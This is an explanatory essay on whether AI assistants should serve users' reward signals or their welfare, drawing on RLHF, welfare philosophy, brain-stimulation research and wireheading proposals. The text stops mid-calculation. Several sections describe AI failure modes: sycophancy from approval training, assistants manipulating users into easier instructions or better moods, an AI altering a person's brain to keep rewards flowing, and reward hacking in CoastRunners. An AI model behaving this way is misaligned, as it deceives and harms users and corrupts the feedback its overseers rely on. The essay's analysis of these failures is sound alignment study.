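# Should a Helpful AI Serve a Person's Reward Signals or Their Welfare?

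## Reward, approval, preference and welfare

An AI assistant acts on a person's behalf by answering questions, buying things, managing a calendar or suggesting what to watch. Its developers have to choose an objective for judging its actions. Some objectives are based on the person's reactions, such as pleasure, clicks, time spent and favourable ratings. Others are based on the person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them, which nobody can observe directly. The two kinds of objective often favour the same action, since someone who needs a train ticket and gets the right one is both pleased and better off, but the choice between them matters when they favour different actions.

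Suppose a person tells an assistant in January to keep them off junk food, then asks it in March to order crisps and ice cream. An assistant that maximises pleasure over the next hour places the order and perhaps adds a chocolate bar. One that maximises approval places the order with a kind message. If the objective is engagement, the assistant may do better to show a menu of forty snacks first and send a discount the next evening, because browsing and returning both count as engagement. An assistant that follows instructions needs a rule for choosing between the two conflicting requests. One that serves welfare cannot decide from the March request alone. It would have to know why the person set the January rule, whether their health is at risk and how much ice cream matters to them on a bad day. It might place the order, check with the person first, or decline.

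People do change their minds about food in this way. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2019) reports field experiments in two home grocery delivery programmes, where shoppers' advance choices differed substantially from their immediate ones. In the Los Angeles experiment, according to the USC Schaeffer Center, over 200 shoppers pre-ordered a basket from a selection of fruit, vegetables and snacks. When the researchers delivered it a week later, they gave the shoppers an unexpected chance to change it. About half of the participants committed themselves to their advance choice when they had the option. However, *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024), which analysed 3,666 choices in a college canteen, found no inconsistency over time at the level of whole meals. Diners who turned down a way to commit themselves were still present-biased,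 meaning they gave extra weight to whatever was immediate.

A change of mind can also reflect temptation or uncertainty, and the Thursday request would be worded the same in either case. People who know they face temptation will give something up to limit their own options, for instance by keeping no junk food at home. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains that people who face uncertainty will give something up to keep their options open until things become clearer.

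### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical scores. The system, or agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule that links situations to actions, to collect more total reward over the long run. The reward function is the rule that gives each situation its value, and the reward signal is the event that indicates reward at a given moment. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, follows a standard textbook in adding two more parts: a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation in the long term, and a model of the environment, which predicts the effects of actions. The value function lets an agent learn to give up reward now for more later. The agent gives no weight to anything the reward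 function leaves out. In Gabriel's example, the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score circled repeatedly, scoring highly, and never finished the race.

Nobody can write down a reward function for a good answer to an open question, so chatbot developers estimate one from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict those verdicts as a score, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. The estimate depends on an assumption about how choices relate to preferences. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out, is Boltzmann rationality:

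P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, a number for how much the person prefers it, and β measures how closely choices follow preferences. If two answers differ by one unit of utility and β is 1, a rater picks the preferred one about 73% of the time. If β is 0, the rater picks each answer half the time. In this model mistakes are random, but a craving pushes the same way every evening, so a system that learned from a person's orders under this assumption would mistake the craving for a preference.

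Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that raters answer narrow questions, such as how well a response follows the instructions, and typically do not speak as the end user. A high score therefore means that an answer resembles others that raters judged good of their kind, which is different from being good for the person who reads it. Training on approval can also produce sycophancy, meaning agreement, praise or validation that pleases the user but that the evidence does not justify.

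### Four meanings of reward

An AI user's "reward" can mean any of four things. One is a reward function in the person's brain. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* describes this as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as having value, from which people learn to value everything else. On this account, food, sex and some social contact are positive rewards, and injury and illness are negative ones. Ice cream is not a reward in the strict sense, because people have to learn to value it. Whether humans have such a function is an open question.

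The word "reward" can also mean a reward signal, an event that indicates reward at a given moment, such as a burst of pleasure or a visible smile. Butlin distinguishes pleasure from the reward function and notes that the relation between them is uncertain. Approval is a favourable judgement of what the AI has just done, such as a thumbs-up. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, propose letting users report their satisfaction while a system learns and using those reports to adjust its reward function. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes and criticises this proposal. Engagement is the clicks, replies and minutes that a platform logs as signs of interest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many recommender systems, the software that selects what a feed or shop displays, are designed on the assumption that whatever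 a user is most likely to engage with is what the user finds most rewarding.

These can easily diverge on the Thursday evening. The person might scroll through the snack menu for half an hour, growing more irritated, which is high engagement with little pleasure. They might give the assistant a thumbs-up for a fast order and then find that the ice cream has melted. Or they might enjoy all of the ice cream and not leave a rating.

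Another possible failure is wireheading the person, which means raising their reward signals directly, without bringing about the things those signals usually indicate. Brain stimulation is the extreme case. Butlin notes that it could produce a high-reward life, on one view of where reward arises in an organism. In a milder case, an assistant that had to maximise smiles could tell jokes all day while the person's rent went unpaid.

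### Theories of welfare

Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" to mean what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or good for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*, health may be part of well-being but is hardly all of it. The usual division of theories of well-being into three kinds comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Even work that criticizes this division still starts from it, such as *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which proposes a broader classification.

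Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. A standard objection is that if only the amount of pleasure counts, an oyster with a faint, steady pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a human being who lived eighty full years. Many people refuse to accept that. A better-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would supply any experience its user liked without the reality. Hedonism does not automatically favour the ice cream, because a hedonist adds up pleasure and pain over the whole life and so weighs tonight's enjoyment against next year's health. An assistant that tracks only the present signal would therefore serve a person's welfare poorly even by hedonist standards.

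Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it fulfils the person's desires. The theory owes much of its popularity to economics. Pleasure is private and hard to compare, but economists could observe people's choices and use them to rank a person's preferences and give each option a utility. The objection is that people want things that are bad for them. The snack order raises a further difficulty because the person has two desires, and the theory needs some way to weigh the one from January against the one from Thursday.

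An objective list contains goods that benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. This fits the way desire seems to work, since people want to write a great novel because they already think it worth doing. The usual objection is that the approach is élitist, because it counts things as good for people who neither like them nor ask for them. Some defenders reply with a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods count only when the person also enjoys or desires them. Others put autonomy on the list. According to the encyclopedia, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself, so someone can consistently believe that ice cream is bad for a person and that nobody may interfere with their eating it.

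### Informed preferences and why they are hard to observe

An informed preference is what someone would want if well informed and thinking clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces how philosophers reached this idea through a series of revisions to the desire theory. If only present desires count, a moment of fury can outweigh the rest of a life. A theorist could instead count all the desires in a life and treat more fulfilment as better, but Parfit's imaginary drug is a counterexample. It is free, always available and gives no pleasure, but causes a strong craving every morning that the next dose satisfies, so by simple addition the addict does well. A theorist can avoid this result by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, which would also favour the January rule over the Thursday order. But an orphan brought up from infancy in a monastery may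 still choose to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Philosophers therefore added the requirement of full information. Even a fully informed mathematician might want above all to count blades of grass, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be the best life for her.

In practice, a designer cannot question the well-informed version of a person, because that version does not exist. Gabriel notes that the designer has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, so the method no longer relies purely on observation. The filter cannot be derived from behaviour alone, because many different reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that even a bias toward simpler explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that a person is systematically minimising their own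 satisfaction.

Asking people what they want helps less than one might hope. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, with short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values all active at once and sometimes in conflict. They also review evidence that people's answers depend on how they are asked. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate, and their preferences can shift depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Requests made in advance, away from immediate temptation, can also be distorted. *Predicting Hunger* (1998) reports an experiment in which participants chose between fruit and junk food for delivery a week later, and their hunger when they chose significantly affected what they picked. Plans for future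 discipline can be unreliable too. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) found that users of a behaviour-change tool weakened their own regimen over time while expecting to strengthen it again soon.

Economists have studied self-control since the 1970s, but largely through cases such as smoking. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) remarks that the desirable course of action in such cases is clear. It is less clear for many of the requests that a general assistant receives, and the assistant may itself change what the person wants.

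### Gabriel's list of targets

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things that an AI could align with, and finds a difficulty in each.

| Target | What the AI does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
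| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them, and those with few opportunities learn to want less |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Full information is compatible with self-destructive aims |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | It does not settle conflicts between people, or what anyone is entitled to |
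| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Someone has to select the values |

Engagement belongs with revealed preferences, because a platform that counts clicks as success assumes that behaviour shows what people want. Approval has no separate row. It is a person's later judgement of whether the AI carried out an instruction or intention, so it has the faults of both, and the person may also misjudge the result. Pleasure appears only indirectly, through one theory of well-being. Informed preferences and well-being are on the welfare side of the question, but they can conflict, since a person could know everything about saturated fat and still prefer the ice cream. Gabriel favours values as the target, partly because the other targets don't take enough account of third parties.

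AI companies combine several of these targets. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, asks the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and well-being. It accepts a user's reliance on the model if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is an informed-preference test. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives more weight to instructions. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because the company would then have to settle moral questions for everyone. It also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that does the user no good.

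### Manipulation, autonomy and paternalism

To manipulate someone is to change what they want or do by bypassing their judgement, for instance through deception, pressure or exploiting a moment of weakness, rather than by giving them information and reasons. An AI can have an incentive to manipulate people even if none of its rules mention manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a system that is rewarded for carrying out whatever instructions it has and aims to maximise its total reward across all of them. It can earn more reward by persuading its user to give easier instructions. An assistant that earned approval for each snack order could likewise learn to bring up snacks late in the afternoon, when the user is hungry.

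Autonomy is a person's capacity to run their own life by their own informed and considered decisions. Someone can lose some of it without being given orders, for example when their choices rest on a falsehood that an assistant told them. Paternalism is acting against someone's expressed choice for their own good. By that definition, an assistant that refuses the Thursday order is paternalistic toward the person who made it, even though it is enforcing that person's own rule. Much then depends on whether the person said in the January conversation what the assistant should do if they later asked it to stop.

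## Using the brain's own reward function as the target

Butlin examines the option of having an assistant promote whatever a person's reward function assigns reward to, rather than what the person orders, likes or asks for. This is attractive because the AI would be aiming at the person's most fundamental values, from which, on this account, they learn all the others.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that AI agents should learn what individual humans value and take their objectives from that. The proposal leaves open what counts as valuing something. People value things in their choices, in their desires and beliefs about what is good, in the worth their brains unconsciously assign to actions, and in what they are disposed to enjoy. Butlin applies the same test to each of these, which is that a life scoring highly on a measure derived from those values must be good for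 the person living it.

Applying the test seems to require a theory of welfare, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Butlin instead uses two rules of thumb. The first is to check a target against the goods that appear in objective list theories: pleasure, happiness and aesthetic experience; friendship and virtue; and "perfectionist" goods, such as knowledge, achievement and the development of abilities. The second is to be wary of any target that would give a high score to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation, since many philosophers think such a life would not be good.

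### The case for a high-reward life

Someone with a high-reward life would have plenty of food and social contact, and little injury or illness. Butlin supposes that people can get high social reward only from real friendships and family relationships. If so, the high-reward life would include those too, and the person would presumably be happy. Perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing, because a person can have good food and good friends for decades without learning or achieving much.

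Butlin's answer draws on intrinsic motivation, the motivation to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable rather than for a prize. Psychologists argue that humans are intrinsically motivated to learn, explore, play and reach goals. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and, separately, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues proposed that progress in learning is itself rewarding, which would explain part of this motivation. If so, nobody could have a high-reward life without gaining knowledge and developing abilities, and other innate rewards might make achievement and excellence part of such a life too.

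Some animal evidence supports a reward of this kind. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1957 experiment in which Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes, which look almost constant to a moving rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which make a changing pattern. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, while rats that began with the vertical stripes rarely switched. Rats also moved toward horizontal stripes when the alternative was plain walls, so stripe direction did not explain the result. The experimenters concluded that animals prefer things slightly more complex than what they are used to, and that experience makes a thing simpler to the animal, so it comes to prefer increasingly complex things. Barto also cites a large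 body of data showing that such behaviour does not depend on an earlier association with food or another biological need. This matters for Butlin's argument, which depends on the reward for learning being innate.

Researchers disagree about what this reward is for. Schmidhuber thinks its sole purpose is to improve the learner's predictions about the world. Barto thinks that control mattered more than prediction in evolution, and that intrinsic motivation builds a broad set of reusable skills. A person could earn a reward for prediction just by observing, whereas a reward for control would favour being able to do things, which is closer to the achievement on Butlin's checklist.

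The premise about friendship is weaker. Butlin only supposes it, and it could be false. If the innate social reward responds to a warm voice or an attentive face, a good enough imitation of a friend would supply it. Little is known either way. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of what neuroscience could contribute to AI safety, lists social instincts, recognition and affection among the innate rewards that neuroscientists understand poorly.

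We also have no general reason to expect an innate reward function to track a person's good. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, models good reward functions as those that lead to evolutionary success across environments, and a life can be successful in that sense and still be miserable. Butlin's test also does not protect other people, because it concerns only whether a person's life is good for that person. It therefore does not address the worry in Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, which points out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists and doubts that human preferences are the right thing to align AI with at all.

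### Where the agent ends and its environment begins

In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the agent's environment. This works for a program playing a video game, because the game produces a score. An animal's environment contains food and predators but no score, so its nervous system has to work out from its senses how good or bad an event is and then generate the reward signal itself.

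Barto therefore locates the agent inside the animal, as the component that handles reward-based learning. The critic, his term for the part that scores events, is also in the nervous system but outside the agent. The agent's "environment" includes the rest of the brain and body as well as the outside world. On this view, a pat on the head, a memory or a passing thought can all trigger a reward signal.

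According to Butlin, how an AI could maximise human reward depends on whether the agent receiving the reward is the whole person or a component of the person's brain. A whole person gets reward from things like meals and company. But if the agent is a brain component, an electrode that produces the right signal gives it everything it was built to pursue. A high-reward life could then consist of brain stimulation, and the reward function would fail the test.

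Experimenters have tried this with rats. The technique goes back to *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954). According to *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats*, Olds and Milner found that rats kept returning to the place in a box where they had received stimulation, and would work to get more. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes later experiments in which a rat stepped on a pedal to receive a shock of at most half a second, delivered to one point in its brain through a pair of fine wires. It received no other reward. Rats whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and no more than about five times an hour after that. When the shock was rewarding, rats pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. At the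 most effective sites, the rate reached 7,000 an hour.

Rewarding sites were common. In an early survey of 76 points in the midbrain and forebrain, rats sought more stimulation at 36 points and avoided it at 11. Stimulating the other 29 had no effect on their motivation.

Olds considered whether the rats were seeking the stimulation or had merely developed a compulsion in a small box. To check, he had hungry rats run a maze with the pedal at the end. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had received no stimulation yet on those mornings, so they must have remembered the goal and headed for it. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with far more painful shocks to their feet than rats running for food after 24 hours without it.

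Whether rats became sated with brain stimulation depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates hunger and other drives, pressed for stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward seemed to become sated. One of them pressed about 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, and about the same number of times in total when it had access for 24 hours. Brain stimulation is therefore not a single reward that animals always prefer to every other.

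A more recent experiment targeted a specific type of cell. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* reports that mice given two levers quickly learned to press the one that switched on a laser for five seconds. The laser activated neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. Control mice, whose neurons did not respond to the light, did not learn to press. When the researchers swapped the levers for three of the mice, those mice switched their preference to match.

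Evidence from people is much thinner. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay region in the middle of the brain, and concludes that her case establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. According to a passage from the report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to make it stronger. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back. One patient with an unusual implant cannot show how most people would react. But if the stimulator did produce high reward, her life is a direct counterexample to the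 idea that high reward is good for a person.

### Wanting, liking and pleasure

A hedonist cannot conclude from how often the woman turned the dial that she at least had a great deal of pleasure. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which describes two other patients, concludes that people will frequently stimulate regions of their brains for reasons other than pleasure.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains how this can happen. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he divides reward into "wanting", "liking" and learning. "Liking" is the pleasurable impact of a reward. "Wanting", in quotation marks, is a pull toward a reward or anything that signals it, and it differs from ordinary wanting, which involves a conscious goal. Someone can feel this pull toward a cigarette while sincerely wanting to give up smoking. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective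 Model of consumer choice* sets out the distinction as Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson define it, and adds that the strength of the pull depends partly on the current state of the brain's dopamine systems.

Researchers can measure "liking" and "wanting" separately in rats. As *On the physiology of jouissance* explains, they judge "liking" from the animal's facial reactions to a taste, some of which other species share, and "wanting" from how hard the animal will work to get it. Interfering with dopamine did not change rats' facial reactions to sugar, and boosting dopamine in humans is not enough to produce pleasure. Berridge concludes that pleasure depends on a small, easily disrupted circuit that does not include the large dopamine system behind "wanting", and suggests that this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

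These findings bear on Butlin's second reason for pessimism, which is that nobody knows how pleasure is related to reward. If pleasure is reward, any very pleasurable life is a high-reward life, including a simulated one. If pleasure is a signal of reward, it can occur without the reward, as when someone is delighted by news that turns out to be false. And if pleasure is only one kind of reward among several, a very pleasurable life may lack the others. Berridge's work makes it hard to treat pleasure and reward as the same thing, but it leaves open which part of his scheme corresponds to the "reward" of reinforcement learning. The choice would matter a great deal, because an assistant that maximised "wanting" could keep a person reaching for the next snack or video without much enjoyment, whereas one that maximised "liking" would at least serve something that hedonists recognise as good.

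### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine raises the same problem without compulsion or physical harm. Its users would have the experience of eating well, seeing their friends and making discoveries. If the brain's critic responds to these experiences as it does to the real events, the reward function gives the life a high score. The life might also include some of the goods on Butlin's checklist, since a person could really learn mathematics inside a simulation. But the friendships would be false, and most of the achievements would not have happened.

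How much this counts against the reward function depends on why people refuse to enter the machine. They may think a simulated life is worse, or they may be showing status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever situation one is already in. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in the machine and could leave. Close to half chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives, and a large majority did when he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison.

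Part of the usual refusal is therefore probably attachment to the familiar, which makes Nozick's original case weaker evidence than it looks. But the reversed case does not show that only experience matters to people. About half of the students chose to exchange a life that was going well for a real one they knew nothing about, even though status quo bias favours staying. Butlin uses the machine only as grounds for wariness, and the reversed experiment does not undermine that use. It does give a reason to be cautious about relying on users' approval. People who have spent a year with an artificial companion might approve of having one partly because it is now the life they know.

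### One reward function, several or none

Butlin also questions whether people have a reward function. Neuroscientists widely accept that humans learn values through more than one system, and if those systems learn from different reward functions, there is no single function for an AI to serve. Barto notes in a footnote that one organism might contain many reinforcement learning agents, each with its own reward signal. An assistant would then need a rule for weighing the systems against each other, which reinforcement learning does not supply. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how humans learn and choose, in which case people may have no reward function at all.

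Mineault and colleagues are more confident that the brain has a reward function, but the one they describe has many separate components, including food, water, sleep, sex, parental care and social recognition. It changes over a lifetime and with the body's needs. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty person, but only until the thirst is gone. Food is a partial exception, because the body can store fat and the reward from eating never fully disappears. Some researchers blame this, together with the wide availability of very tasty food, for the obesity epidemic. An assistant that used only the food component as its target would have ordered the crisps and ice cream.

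Mineault and colleagues review several ways to find out what the brain's reward function is. One starts from the discovery that many dopamine neurons report a prediction error, meaning the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. In the standard model this error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward at this moment, V(s) is the total future reward the animal expected just before, V(s′) is what it expects now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Rearranging the equation gives the reward:

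r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Suppose γ is 1 and a recording shows a prediction error of 2 while the animal's expectation falls from 5 to 3. The reward was then 2 + 5 − 3 = 4. If the expectation had stayed at 5, the reward would have been 2. Researchers therefore need to know the animal's expectations as well as its dopamine activity. Dopamine neurons also do not all carry the same signal.

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, works backward from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. It assumes that the behaviour is more or less rational, and it has so far worked only for small problems. It can also confuse what someone enjoys with what they expect to lead to enjoyment. A system that watched someone save money for years, for example, might infer that they wanted a large bank balance for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that common methods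 for learning rewards tend to assign high reward to situations where a person only expects high reward later. In the paper's simple example, even slight confusion of this kind leads to severe misalignment.

Researchers can also train artificial neural networks on different objectives and see which network's internal activity best matches brain recordings. So far, this has ruled out few of the objectives the brain might have. On nine sets of visual data, the best match between networks and brains hardly improved in six years. In a language study, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English-only speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. A close match is therefore weak evidence of what the brain's own objective is.

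The clearest success comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and while it practises, its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note comes out better than expected and fire less when it comes out worse. This shows how a brain can turn something learned from another animal into an internal reward. It falls far short of describing the reward function of a particular human being, which is what an assistant would need.

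Many of these researchers instead want to give AI systems some of the drives that people have. Mineault and colleagues want to identify human rewards so that developers can build in the desirable ones and leave out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work they summarise, likewise hopes to copy the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, which he traces to relatively simple circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The aim is an AI that cares about people, which it could do without maximising anyone's reward. Developers would also need a standard from outside the reward function to choose which drives to copy, since that function presumably includes aggression too.

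### Why a learner's desires differ from its reward

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes also gives a reason to doubt that a reward function represents what a person wants. The argument concerns learners that build a model of the world and use it to plan. Such a learner cannot look up its own reward function. It can only experience rewards and form expectations about what will be good. Byrnes calls these expectations desires, and they are attached to things in the learner's model of the world, such as friends, food or a particular song. When a situation turns out better or worse than the learner expected, a simple learning rule adjusts the desires that were active at the time. For example, if the learner rated an outcome at 10 and the reward was −5, the rule lowers the rating. But the learner plans using its desires, which are usually about the world and not about reward.

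A child learns that sweets are good, and years later reads that sweets produce a certain pattern of brain activity. The person now has another way to predict the reward, but does not start to crave the brain activity. Learning happens when a prediction fails, and the idea of sweets already predicts the reward correctly, so no error remains to make the idea of the brain activity attractive. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly describes reward as strengthening the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, so that they are more likely to occur again.

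Byrnes thinks that almost everyone has a weak desire for reward itself, in that they would like to feel good, other things being equal, but that almost no one cares only about reward. People also care how their own desires change. Byrnes would not mind if his favourite ice cream flavour changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if the innate parts of his brain gradually stopped him loving his children, even if every step followed correctly from his reward function. An AI that served the reward function would have no reason to treat the two changes differently.

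This suggests targeting a person's learned values rather than their innate ones. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala proposes something similar, defining human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which is its estimate of long-term reward. Love for one's children would then count in its own right, but so would whatever a person learned from bad experiences or from a product that an assistant taught them to crave.

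The difference between desire and reward can also shrink. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI whose developers reward it by pressing a button would, with the right set-up, come to want the button pressed, much as a person gets hooked on an addictive drug. Someone who has never had a stimulator doesn't particularly want one, but the woman with the thalamic electrode wanted hers and also wanted someone to take it away. An assistant could not have learned from her reward function, if she had one, which of those wishes to respect.

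## Assistants that can tamper with a person's satisfaction signals

An assistant cannot observe a person's reward circuits, but it can observe their face and voice. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed basing an AI's reward on such signals. He argued that fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would fail because rules are ambiguous, and a very intelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He wanted machines to value people's happiness instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as an innate value, so that people's happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done and their unhappiness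 discouraged it.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also suggested rewarding machines for people's predicted future happiness and for measures of their quality of life, such as health and wealth. A machine rewarded for human company might force itself on people, so he proposed rewarding it when people wanted to be with it. That reward is close to engagement, because an assistant trained on it would be rewarded whenever its user preferred talking to it over talking to anyone else.

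Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that the original proposal could fail because an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness. In his illustration, an AI earns rewards by helping a human, then operates on the human's brain so that the rewards keep coming whether it helps or not. An assistant could do something similar without surgery by learning which compliments make a particular user smile and giving them constantly.

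### Judging the future by the present person

Hibbard's proposed fix starts from the view that people cannot accurately write down their own values. He cites experiments in which men looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive one. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it. An AI would therefore have to learn people's values statistically, much as translation software learns from large samples of text. But an AI powerful enough to learn those values well would be dangerous until it had learned them.

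To get around this, Hibbard divides the work between two agents. One builds a model of the world and the people in it but takes no actions. It learns by observing people, including their conversations with many assistants that each talk to only one person. The other agent acts in the world and uses the finished model to evaluate possible futures.

In Hibbard's first version, the acting agent would ask the simulated person in each possible future to rate their recent experience between 0 and 1. This has the same flaw as rewarding smiles, since a suitably altered person might rate anything at 1. He therefore changed who gives the rating:

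- original rule: value of a future = the rating given by the person as they would be in that future
- repaired rule: value of a future = the rating given by the person as they are now

Under the repaired rule, a simulation of each person as they are now explores an interactive picture of the future and rates it, and the agent averages the ratings. Suppose a keen gardener would give 0.2 to a future in which she lies contentedly in bed all day, but an altered version of her, living that life, would give it 1. The original rule scores this future at 1 and the repaired rule at 0.2, so the agent gains nothing by altering her.

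In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard compares this to his own reasons for avoiding methamphetamine addiction. Addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his relationship with his wife, but he judges that future by what he values now.

The repair removes the gain from altering the judge, but people may still endorse some changes to themselves. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, leaves open how current people would rate futures in which their values had changed. He also says that the agent would relearn its models of people periodically, perhaps at every step. The "present person" would then keep changing, and on the Thursday evening would be the one craving ice cream. Any change the AI had caused by accident would also become part of the standard at the next update. The design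 also needs simulated people who answer as the real ones would. Hibbard describes the design as computable in principle but not in practice, and in his book he calls it intrusive.

### A signal that the situation can distort

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in a general form. Let s be the state of the world after the AI acts, and u(s) the person's true evaluation of that state. The AI does not observe u(s). It observes a signal

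r = d_s(u(s))

where d_s is whatever the state does to the evaluation on its way to the AI. In an ordinary state d_s changes nothing and the signal is accurate. If the AI has tampered with its sensor so that it always reports 1, d_s turns every evaluation into a 1. Everitt and Hutter's main example is a chess program with a judge, but u(s) could equally be how well an evening went for someone, and r their smile at the end of it.

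A standard reinforcement learner chooses the action with the highest expected r, so tampering is a good plan if the agent is clever enough to think of it. A utility agent instead chooses the action with the highest expected u(s), so it gains nothing from a false signal. But its designers have to write u down, which is hard when the task is something like making humans happy. An intermediate design treats r as evidence about an unknown u and chooses the action with the highest expected u.

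Russell (2017) drew the same distinction in workshop slides, describing a "reward signal" as a human action that provides information rather than reward, and added that this avoids wireheading. On this view, a thumbs-up is like a reading from a room thermometer. Holding the thermometer over a kettle raises the reading without warming the room, and you no longer know how warm the room is. In an assistance game, a robot shares a person's objective without knowing it at the start. Class slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), which summarise Russell's approach, accordingly conclude that such a robot is worse off if it modifies the human.

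That conclusion depends on whether the AI realises that its action would corrupt the signal. Suppose an assistant can spend an evening helping someone deal with a debt, which has a true value of 0.7 and produces a signal of 0.7. It could instead use what it knows about the person's moods to talk them into feeling wonderful, which produces a signal of 1.0. The true value of that evening is 0.1 if the talk corrupted the signal, and 1.0 if it did not, because the person would then really be as well off as the signal indicates.

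| Action | Signal | True value if manipulation corrupts the signal | True value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Manipulate | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An assistant that maximises the signal manipulates, because 1.0 is more than 0.7. One that treats the signal as evidence has to estimate p, the chance that manipulation corrupts the signal. The expected true value of manipulating is then

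0.1p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 − 0.9p

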